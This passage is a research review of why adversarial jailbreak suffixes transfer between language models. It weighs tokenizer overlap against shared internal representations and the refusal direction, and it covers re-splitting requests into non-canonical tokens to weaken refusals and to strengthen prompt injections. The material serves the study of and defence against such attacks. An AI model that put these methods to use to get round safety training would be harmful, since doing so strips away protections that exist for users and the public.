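Attacks found on Qwen and Llama 3, whose tokenizers are nearly the same as the target's, have an average transfer rate of 61.0% on GPT-3.5, compared with 59.8% for attacks found on Vicuna and Llama 2. On GPT-4, both pairs average 12.2%. The comparison is fairer because each pair contains one model that is easy to attack and one that is harder. The first successful suffix took an average of 22 search steps on Qwen and 61 on Llama 3, and 12 on Vicuna and 173 on Llama 2.

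The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tokenizer. Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer, but Llama 2's suffixes did better than Vicuna's by 17 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and by 27 on Gemini.

These results don't show that the tokenizer is irrelevant, for two reasons. First, all the rates are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the researchers tested only 41 requests. Each request would then account for 2.4 percentage points, and a real advantage of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Second, they tried up to 20 suffixes for each request and counted it as a success if any one of them worked. Some of the Llama 2 suffixes may have reached GPT-3.5 with all their tokens intact, and those may have been the ones that succeeded. Reporting whether each suffix succeeded and how many of its tokens changed would show whether they were. The targets are also old models, from 2023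 and 2024.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than in the other direction. The two tokenizers split most suffixes almost identically, so mismatched tokens are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Why 49% and 84% are not comparable

Nurlanov and colleagues draw a different conclusion from two percentages mentioned earlier. They take them as confirmation that searching on several models at once finds attack patterns that hold across vocabularies. Vocabularies overlap by 49.0% on average, but different tokenizers' versions of suffixes built this way match by 84.0%.

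Vocabulary overlap counts every entry once, so a rare Chinese word has the same weight as " the". It also depends heavily on vocabulary size. Gemini's vocabulary has 256,000 entries and Llama 2's has 32,000, so Llama 2's could contain at most 12.5% of Gemini's entries. It contains 9%, while Gemini's contains 85% of Llama 2's entries. The average of these two figures, 47%, doesn't describe the overlap in either direction.

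Suffix consistency counts only the tokens in one string. The seven tokens of "The key is in the house." are common enough to be in almost any large vocabulary, so the sentence would probably score close to 100% however much the vocabularies overlap. By that standard, 84% might be low. Judging whether it is high for a suffix would require the same calculation on ordinary text and on random token strings.

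The averages for suffixes built on several models (84.0%) and on one (81.1%) use the same measure, but the difference is only about 0.6 of a token in a suffix of 20. Most of it comes from comparisons that involve Baichuan2, a Chinese model that was neither a source nor a target in the transfer tests. Without Baichuan2, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%, a difference of about 0.2 of a token. The share of Llama 2's tokens that also appear in the GPT version is slightly lower for suffixes built on several models (84%) than for those built on one (86%), the opposite of what a tokenizer explanation would require.

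Such small differences are unlikely to explain the improvement in transfer. Adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 as source models raised the success rate from 68.3% to 82.9% on GPT-3.5 and from 31.7% to 51.2% on Gemini. Most of that gain probably came from something other than the survival of tokens, such as less overfitting to one model.

### Do mixed tokenizers make better sources?

Nurlanov and colleagues also call searching across tokenizers the key driver of transfer. Their results for different combinations of source models allow a rough test of this claim.

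| Sources | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 + Vicuna (same tokenizer) | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Vicuna + Qwen (two tokenizers) | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Qwen (two tokenizers) | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen (two tokenizers) | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen (three tokenizers) | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The source pairs with two different tokenizers did at least as well on every target as the pair that shared one. Assuming there were 41 requests, they led by three requests on GPT-3.5, zero or one on GPT-4, and zero or five on Gemini. This is weak support for mixing tokenizers. The pairs also differ in training, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and Qwen is a separate model. Separating the two effects would require a second source model that uses Llama 2's tokenizer but was trained independently.

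As evidence for their claim, the researchers cite attack success on GPT-4 rising from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 is among the source models. But Llama 3 replaces Llama 2 in that combination, and the same change lowered success from 82.9% to 61.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 51.2% to 41.5% on Gemini. If a greater variety of tokenizers were the main cause of transfer, the change should not have reduced success on two of the three targets. The paper's headline results use whichever combination did best on each target.

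RAILS also transferred better than GCG, with a success rate of 51.2% on Gemini compared with 12.5%. This doesn't isolate the effect of mixed tokenizers either, because RAILS selects its final suffixes more carefully and tries more of them. Without these advantages and the new loss, its success rate on Llama 2 itself was 42%, compared with 45% for GCG and 80% for the full method.

### Evidence on both sides from older suffixes

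A shared tokenizer is neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to transfer. Meade and colleagues' Vicuna suffixes failed on Llama2-7B-Chat, which uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna, but had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, which uses a different one.

A shared tokenizer could still make transfer more likely. Llama2-7B-Chat resists most suffixes, so we can't tell from its result whether matching tokens would help against an easier target. The models without preference optimisation are a better test. Among these, suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B, which has the same tokenizer. Of the two models with other tokenizers, MPT-7B-Chat was somewhat vulnerable and OpenChat-3.5-7B sometimes resisted. We would expect this pattern if a shared tokenizer helped a little, but Guanaco and Vicuna both descend from Llama, so their similar training could explain it just as well.

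Zou and colleagues had more success across tokenizers. Suffixes they developed on Llama-based models worked nearly 100% of the time on Pythia-12B, which uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary. However, a plain request to begin with a phrase of agreement worked about as well. Because Pythia complies so easily, this result is weak evidence about whether the particular tokens in a suffix matter.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

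The fourteen TokSuite models from Altıntaş and colleagues come closest to filling the bottom left cell. Each has about a billion parameters outside the embeddings, and a string that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same embedding in each of those models. The tokenizers include those of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and ByT5, which uses single bytes.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models on about 5,000 multiple-choice items in five languages. They began with easy questions, such as the capital of France, and native speakers altered them as real users might, with typing errors, missing accents or decorative Unicode letters. The measure was the relative loss of accuracy,

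drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered) / accuracy on original.

Drops are relative to the starting score, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. Average drops ranged from 0.17 for TokenMonster, which has a small English-only vocabulary, to 0.27 for Tekken. Decorative letters caused drops of 0.51 to 0.61 in thirteen of the models, but only 0.11 in the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text.

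Model size made less difference. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer had average drops of 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at 1 billion and 0.22 at 7 billion. The researchers also retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the unequal amounts in the main experiment did not explain the differences in robustness.

These results show that a tokenizer can change how a model responds to unusual text even when training is almost identical, so it could plausibly affect how a model responds to adversarial suffixes too. But TokSuite measures accuracy on text with natural errors, and nobody appears to have published a study of attack transfer between its models.

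Such a study would need some preparation, because these base models haven't learned to refuse requests. Researchers could give all fourteen the same safety training, or choose a target behaviour that doesn't depend on refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-2. Testing suffixes from each model on all the others would give 182 combinations of source and target. The tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 split English text almost identically, while at the other extreme each token is a single byte. If matching tokens matter, the success rate should fall steadily as fewer of a suffix's tokens stay the same under the target's tokenizer.

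The study would also need pairs of models with the same tokenizer, and TokSuite has only one standard-size model per tokenizer. Researchers could train second copies of a few models from the same starting values, with the training text in a different order. The difference between how often attacks transfer to these copies and how often they transfer to models with other tokenizers would be a direct estimate of how much a shared tokenizer contributes.

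## How much of the transfer do shared learned representations explain?

If matching tokens account for little of the known transfer, shared representations are the most likely alternative explanation. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the same change often fools other classifiers. In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that photographs contain many faint patterns that help predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. They argued that classifiers trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses one of these patterns affects every classifier that learned it.

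To test this, they altered photographs so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new classifier only on these photographs, labelled with the first classifier's wrong answers. The new classifier labelled unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats.

Image classifiers like these have no tokenizer, so attacks can transfer between neural networks without one.

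### Comparing models by which prompts they place together

Angell and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that works for models with different vocabularies and vectors of different lengths. They used one from Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that models are converging on similar representations. The measure compares only which prompts have vectors close together in each model, not the vectors' values.

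The researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each prompt, after 80% of the layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. If G₁ is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbours in the first model, and G₂ the same set for the second, then

similarity = (links in both G₁ and G₂) / (links in at least one of them).

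Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest in model 1 | Nearest in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | soup | soup |
| How do I make soup? | bread | bread |
| How do I sort a list in Python? | shopping list | shopping list |
| How do I write a shopping list? | sorting a list | soup |

The two models share three links. The last prompt adds one link found only in model 1 and one found only in model 2, for a total of five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

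With 10,000 prompts, two models whose neighbours were picked at random would share about one neighbour in a hundred, for a similarity of about 0.005. At a similarity of 0.5, which few pairs in the study exceeded, two models share about 67 neighbours in a hundred.

### Similarity and transfer in 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all released in 2024, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. They define a prompt's strength on a model as the average score of its ten answers, whereas success, as before, depends on the best answer.

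For each pair of models, they asked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their measure, AUROC, has a simple meaning. Pick at random one prompt that succeeded on the target and one that failed:

AUROC = chance that the successful prompt was the stronger one on the source.

A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict transfer, and 1 means that it predicts transfer perfectly. They averaged the values for the two directions.

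No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but AUROCs varied widely among dissimilar pairs, and some were high. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) called this a loose correlation. The correlation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but the study includes only six of those, which make 15 distinct pairs. The paper counts 380 pairs in all, but neither measure depends on direction, so only 190 are distinct. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

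The AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If 500 of 1,000 prompts succeed on the source but only the ten strongest succeed on the target, the AUROC is 1, although only 2% of the successful attacks transferred. Some strategies also work better than others on nearly every model, which would raise the AUROC even for pairs of models with little in common.

The bigger problem is that pairs from different families were less similar, as Angell pointed out in the talk. We would expect this, since models in one family often share training data or learned from one another, but they also usually share a tokenizer. Because 57 of the 190 pairs are within a family, the correlation alone would also fit the shared-token explanation.

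The existing data could partly separate the effect of matching tokens from that of shared representations. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 split English text almost identically, while Gemma splits it differently. If matching tokens explain the transfer, attacks should transfer better in the 42 pairs that combine Llama with Qwen than in pairs with equally similar representations among the 91 that include one Gemma model. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

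### Making the source more like the target

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity of three pairs directly. In each pair they trained a student from one family on the answers of a teacher from another:

- Llama-3.1 8B taught Qwen-2.5 7B.
- Qwen-2.5 7B taught Llama-3.2 3B.
- Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B.

The student was trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which the student itself had written before the training began. It therefore never saw how its teacher responds to a harmful request. According to Angell, this kind of training destroys a student's tendency to refuse if the refusals are left out.

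Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. For Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 14B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. Distillation within a family, such as from Llama-3 8B into a 3B model, had almost no effect, probably because those models were already very similar.

The first of two transfer tests used a fixed set of 10,329 prompts, selecting those that were strong on the student and averaging their scores on the teacher. This average rose during training in all three pairs because the selection changed. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 30 of them work on the teacher. If training makes the student resist 40 of the other 70, the transfer rate rises from 30% to 50%, although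 the same 30 prompts work as before. The student had therefore become a better guide to its teacher's weaknesses, which is useful to an attacker but is a weaker claim than that the prompts became more effective.

One jailbreak strategy in the set, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, worked very well on Qwen-2.5 7B but not on Llama-3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen model started to refuse it too, even though nothing in the training data dealt with that jailbreak. Angell observed this only for this strategy and was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from it.

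The second test is more convincing. The researchers ran GCG from scratch on each student, before and after distillation, and tried the new suffixes on the teacher. In all three pairs, the suffixes found after distillation transferred better, regardless of how strong a suffix had to be against the student to be counted. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest models and roughly 50% or more for the larger ones.

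This is the strongest evidence so far that tokenizers don't fully explain transfer. Distillation changed neither the student's tokenizer nor any part of the teacher, so a better match between tokens can't have caused the improvement. The Gemma–Qwen pair is the most informative because its tokenizers differ considerably. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a shared tokenizer contributes, and some of the transfer that existed before distillation could still depend on matching tokens.

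The increased similarity may also not have caused the gain. GCG optimizes a suffix to produce a target answer, which the researchers generated with each model after switching off its refusals. A distilled student writes more like its teacher, so its target answers used wording that the teacher was more likely to produce. That could improve transfer even if the two models represented the prompts no more similarly than before. The researchers also used the best checkpoint from each distillation run, which gives the distilled models a small advantage. A good control would train the same student on the answers of a third, unrelated model. If the student's suffixes then transferred to the original target model just as well, similarity to that model couldn't be the reason.

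Only two of the 33 strategies in the fixed set of prompts use adversarial suffixes generated by GCG. They account for about 6% of the prompts, and most of the other strategies use plain language or a simple encoding. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. It suggests that natural language exploits what the models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. But a cipher works only if the model can decode it, and models differ in that ability. Tokenizers also split enciphered text into unusual tokens, and they split it differently from one another, so the shared-token explanation would predict the same result.

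### Suffixes and the refusal direction

For suffixes, the best evidence on what happens inside the model comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They built on a discovery by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors largely controls whether it refuses. To find it, they averaged the vectors for many harmful prompts and for many harmless ones, each taken at the final token of the prompt, and subtracted:

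refusal direction r = average vector for harmful prompts − average vector for harmless prompts.

Adding r to the model's vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing r makes it answer harmful ones.

A suffix changes the vector of a prompt from a to a′. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues split this change into two parts:

- push = (a · r) − (a′ · r), the movement away from refusal;
- sideways shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) that is at right angles to r.

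In two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), with a = (5, 2) and a′ = (1, 6). The push is 5 − 1 = 4. The sideways shift is also 6 − 2 = 4, but it doesn't change the model's position along the refusal direction.

The researchers' 10,000 suffixes per model consisted of 100 for each of 100 harmful questions, and they tried every suffix on the 99 questions it wasn't built for. The table shows how much the odds of success multiply when one factor increases by one standard deviation, with each factor analysed separately. (The paper gives the logarithms of these numbers.)

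| Factor | Qwen-2.5 3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Sideways shift | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Similarity of the two questions | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

For example, if a suffix on Qwen had a 5% chance of success, one standard deviation more push would raise it to about 41%. The last row uses the model's own vectors to compare the question the suffix was built for with the question it was tried on, and this comparison has a small effect. When the researchers analysed push, sideways shift and the question's own alignment with refusal together, push remained important in all four models. The effect of sideways shift shrank, and it became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2.

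The size of these effects is not very surprising, because the refusal direction is constructed to be close to what makes a model refuse. A suffix that gets an answer will therefore nearly always have reduced the activation along it. The push describes how a suffix works but doesn't explain why one model's suffix also pushes another model. There is some evidence that the push is a cause of success. When the researchers changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% with two of the others.

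These results cover transfer between questions on the same model. The study tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. From Llama to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 3.8. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that no factor had a clear effect.

Representation similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because Llama is exactly as similar to Qwen as Qwen is to Llama. Mismatched tokens are also an unlikely cause, as noted earlier. Llama 3.2's greater resistance is a more likely one. A suffix that overcomes Llama's refusals may have more than enough push for Qwen, while one with just enough push for Qwen may fall short on Llama. To test this, someone could measure each suffix's push in both models. If shared representations explain transfer, the push in one should predict the push in the other, and more accurately for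 more similar models.

Two other studies add indirect support. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. If different jailbreaks work through a common mechanism, results from human-written ones may also apply to suffixes. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes classifiers that use a model's internal vectors for a jailbreak prompt to predict whether the prompt will also work on a fine-tuned version of that model. For versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy increased with depth and levelled off at about 75% from roughly the 15th layer. If the tokens alone determined which prompts transfer, the early layers, which are closest to the tokens, should have been about as informative as the later ones. But all these versions descend from one model and presumably keep its tokenizer,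 so the result can't show whether sharing a tokenizer helps attacks transfer.

### Same behaviour, different coordinates

Two models can group prompts in the same way and still use different vectors for them. For example, rotating all of a model's vectors would change the vectors but leave every prompt with the same neighbours. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes to this the finding that attacks on the input often transfer while attacks on a model's internal vectors usually don't.

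They start with a simple network whose output for an input x is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the internal vector and the weights w read the output from it. A second network computes exactly the same outputs but arranges its internal vectors differently. Suppose the first stores a certain score in coordinate 1 and reads it from there, while the second stores the same score in coordinate 2. Any input that fools the first network also fools the second, because their outputs are always equal. Now suppose an attacker bypasses the input and adds 1 directly to coordinate 1. The first network's output changes by 1 and the second's doesn't change at all.

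In general, if the second arrangement is a random rotation of the first and the vectors have H coordinates, the average share of the effect that carries over, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 4,096, the vector length in Llama-3 8B, this is about 1.2%, and it is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the pixels worked nearly as well on the other classifiers as on the source classifier. Attacks that changed the internal vectors mostly failed on the others, although some attacks on the first layer partly transferred.

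For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, each a set of 80 vectors that an attacker inserts where the model expects the embeddings of tokens. The attacker can adjust the vectors freely, so they don't correspond to any text. The researchers optimised soft prompts on eight models and tried them on others with the same vector length. The prompts worked to varying degrees on the models they were optimised on, but had almost no effect on the others. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning.

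The researchers compared vectors for the same texts in two ways. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independently trained models. A second measure, which ignores rotations, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models. Some of them therefore organise text in nearly the same way, but in unrelated coordinates. The neighbour measure used by Angell and colleagues also ignores rotations, so it is suitable for studying attacks made of text but couldn't predict whether a soft prompt transfers.

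The soft prompts' results varied a lot between repeated runs. For comparison with text attacks, the researchers used older results by Zou and colleagues instead of running GCG on the same eight models. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is therefore less well controlled for language models than for image classifiers.

A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, contrasts text, which enters a model through "a shared, discrete tokenizer", with images, which each model converts in its own way. Models from different developers can receive the same text but often use different tokenizers, even though this contrast seems to give the tokenizer a central role. In the simple network above, a tokenizer would be the first step of φ. If two models with different tokenizers responded identically to every text, the same text attacks would work on both.

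The proof's weak point is its assumption that the two networks agree on every input, including the attack. Real models agree mainly on ordinary text. A theory of transfer has to explain whether they also agree on a meaningless suffix, and in practice they often don't. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that accept both text and images and built GCG suffixes on two at a time. A single suffix's success rate on the other 14 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. There were signs of better transfer to models built on the same language model as the source, but those models share both its tokenizer and much of its training.

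### From shared tokens to shared meaning

An experiment on single models suggests how the importance of tokens may change as a model learns. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) briefly trained a model on one deliberately wrong example and measured how far the error spread. In one test, they taught the model to prefer "tall" to "taller" in a particular sentence, then checked whether it had also become more likely to drop the "-er" from other comparatives and from nouns made from verbs, like "teacher".

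The experiment used 98 such sentences and RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the error, where 0 means the error didn't spread. Two words share a token here if the tokenizer splits both into several pieces and the last piece is the same.

| Model | Do the words share a token? | Same kind of word | Other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
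| Untrained | yes | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Untrained | no | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Trained | yes | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Trained | no | 1.87 | −0.01 |

In the untrained model, the error spread only between words that shared a token, regardless of their grammar, but in the trained model it spread within one kind of word, whether or not the words shared a token. The value of 1.87 means the odds of the error rose more than sixfold. Tokenization still had some influence after training. Within one kind of word, the effect was 3.32 if both words were single tokens and 0.95 if both consisted of several tokens with different endings.

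Rozner and Shain also followed a second model, Pythia 1.4B, through its training, using sentences such as "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object. After 512 training steps, an error spread about equally to sentences with the same construction and to near-copies without it. By step 2,000 the spread to the two groups had begun to differ, and by the end of training the error spread much more strongly to sentences with the same construction.

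These experiments are only an analogy for transfer between models, since they involve no attacks and each concerns a single model. They still suggest that two models with different tokenizers could come to treat the same text alike, because what a model learns about words gradually outweighs how its tokenizer divides them. Under-trained tokens would be an exception, because the model has had little chance to learn about them.

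## What happens when the same text is split into different tokens?

If a model depends more on what words mean than on how its tokenizer splits them, it should respond similarly when the same text is split differently. Researchers can test this on a single model by keeping the text fixed and changing only the tokens. Chat models still understand most text that is split differently, but they refuse harmful requests less reliably.

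### Counting the splittings

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2^(n−1) possible splittings, or 32 for the six letters of "lowest". The vocabulary allows fewer, because every piece has to be an entry. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "low" can be low, lo-w or l-o-w, and "est" can be est, es-t or e-s-t. No entry contains both the "w" and the "e", so "lowest" must be cut between them and has 3 × 3 = 9 splittings, of which only low-est is canonical.

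A real vocabulary can allow many of the possible ways to split a word. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 ways to split "Tokens" with the Llama 2 vocabulary. Six letters allow only 32, so the count presumably includes the marker that this tokenizer puts in front of a word, which raises the maximum to 64. The paper's abstract can be split in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways.

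A model assigns a probability to each splitting of a text, as it does to any sequence of tokens. The canonical splitting usually gets nearly all the probability because models are trained almost entirely on text split that way. Exceptions occur even in ordinary English. For " tongueless", Gemma gave 52% of the probability to " tongue"-"less" and 47% to the three-token canonical splitting.

### How much ability survives

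*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. The models received each question in its usual tokens, in a random split into smaller tokens, and as single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran a similar test on six benchmarks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its usual score each model lost on average.

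| Model | Language of the questions | Random splitting | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mainly English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mainly English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | mainly English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

These averages somewhat overstate how well the models cope, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On one set of science questions, most with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. By the table's measure, it kept 42% of its score, although guessing alone would give about 25% accuracy. Guessing hardly helps with school maths problems, so they give a clearer picture. With single characters, Qwen's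 accuracy on these problems fell from 87% to 79%, Llama's from 82% to 66%, and OLMo's from 74% to 38%.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies and lost about twice as much in the second. The benchmarks differ, so language may not be the whole reason, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found smaller losses in English than in most other languages. Sensitivity was greater in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Longer input doesn't explain most of the loss, which remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splittings within about 5% of the canonical length.

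Splitting text differently can improve a model's accuracy on some tasks. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100-000-0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 37% to 70%. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 67% to 74% when it received each letter separately. The letter-counting result supports the earlier suspicion that many "glitch tokens" that fail only a counting test are ordinary tokens whose spelling the model hasn't fully learned.

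### Where the tolerance comes from

Base models have had only the original training on large amounts of text. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 wrote garbled text full of doubled letters and repetitions when given a request as single characters. At best, 32% of the words they produced were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement over the base models came with supervised fine-tuning.

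Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways to see which part of the procedure mattered. After normal fine-tuning, 79% of its words were common English ones. The figure was 7% when they joined each instruction to its answer with no template between them, and 18% when they kept the template but replaced the instructions and answers with ordinary passages cut in two. The template could be as simple as the words "Question" and "Answer". The model apparently has to learn that the request and the reply are separate turns.

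One explanation is that models treat unusual token splits as misspellings. A base model continues text in the same style, so it continues the apparent mistakes and produces nonsense. A fine-tuned model has learned to answer fluently even when the prompt is badly written.

Two further tests support this. In the first, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat a re-split word and correct any typing errors. The base version succeeded 91% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92%, so the base model recognised the words about as well. In the second, they had to say which of two words was misspelled, when one was a real misspelling in its usual tokens and the other was a correct word in unusual tokens. The base version was right 48% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 56%, both close to chance. The second result is weaker evidence, because the models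 would also score near chance if they were bad at the task.

So fine-tuning seems to teach the model to reply well, while much of the understanding is already there. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found signs of both stages in OLMo-2-7B. As the original training progressed, re-splitting a prompt changed the model's internal vectors less and less, except in the final layer, where it changed them more. The model's success on re-split programming problems then rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning. Its success on normally split problems rose at the same time, so some of the gain came from the model improving in general.

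Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, when given text as single characters, in effect put many of its canonical (usual) tokens back together. They compared each model's internal vectors with its table of embeddings, listed the five best-matching tokens at each position, and checked how many of the text's canonical tokens appeared on these lists. On easy science questions, the best layer recovered 97% of the canonical tokens in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

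The models' answers depend on this reconstruction. Removing the components for the recovered tokens from the early layers onward reduced accuracy substantially, while removing them only from late layers made little difference. But the recovery score is a poor predictor of which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen had the lowest score of the three and lost only 2.3 percentage points on these questions, whereas Llama lost 35.8.

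### Refusals survive less well

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) asked whether a model's refusals carry over to new splittings as well as its understanding does. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). On 15 harmless quiz questions, accuracy declined gradually as the splitting moved further from the canonical one. They then searched for splittings of harmful requests that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, without changing any characters.

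They compared this with GCG, AutoDAN, and FFA, which wraps the request in a fixed deceptive story. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a full and relevant answer. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical tokens) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
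| Different splitting | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GCG | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| FFA | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| AutoDAN with a different splitting | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Re-splitting was the strongest single attack on Llama 3, but not on the other two models. GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, gave its highest mark for harmfulness to 24% of Llama 3's answers to re-split requests, 11% of OLMo 2's and 6% of Gemma 2's, compared with about 1% or less for the unmodified requests. The comparison is a little unfair to GCG, which had only 100 search steps here, while Zou and colleagues used 500. All three models are also small and date from 2024, and larger models may behave differently.

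Combining re-splitting with AutoDAN's text worked much better on OLMo 2 than either did alone. On Llama 3, adding AutoDAN's text made re-splitting less effective. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks, so the jailbreak wording may have made the model more likely to refuse even when the request itself was in unfamiliar tokens.

They also tested re-splitting in a prompt injection, where an attacker had added an instruction to someone else's harmless request, telling the model to print an offensive phrase. Changing only how that instruction was split into tokens raised the success rate from 6% to 77% on Llama 3, from 37% to 75% on Gemma 2 and from 24% to 48% on OLMo 2. The check looked for the exact phrase, so it missed cases in which a model misspelled or censored it.

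Geh and colleagues attribute the gap between understanding and refusal to the amount of training behind each. The original training covers enough text for a model to connect many splittings of a word with its meaning. Safety training is a comparatively small adjustment, and all of its examples are in canonical tokens. The researchers argue that developers may need to build safety into the original training.

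This is plausible, but the search results alone don't establish it. When researchers search a huge number of splittings for ones that make the model comply, they will find its worst cases, and nobody searched for splittings that destroy its understanding. Randomly chosen splittings make a fairer comparison. Geh and colleagues also tested these and found that the canonical splitting tended to produce the least compliance, but they report this for only one harmful request.

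The explanation also has to account for the results of Zheng and colleagues. Models learn to reply fluently from fine-tuning on canonical tokens too, yet this ability carries over to re-split text. One possible reason is that a fluent reply suits almost any request, while a refusal depends on recognising a particular kind of request, which is harder if the text looks misspelled. Measuring how far re-splitting moves a harmful request along the refusal direction, as Ball, Hasrati and colleagues did for suffixes, would be a good test of this.

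Other late changes to a model show a similar gap. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that after researchers edited or deleted particular facts in five open models, 38.6% of alternative splittings brought back the original answer.

### Who can use it

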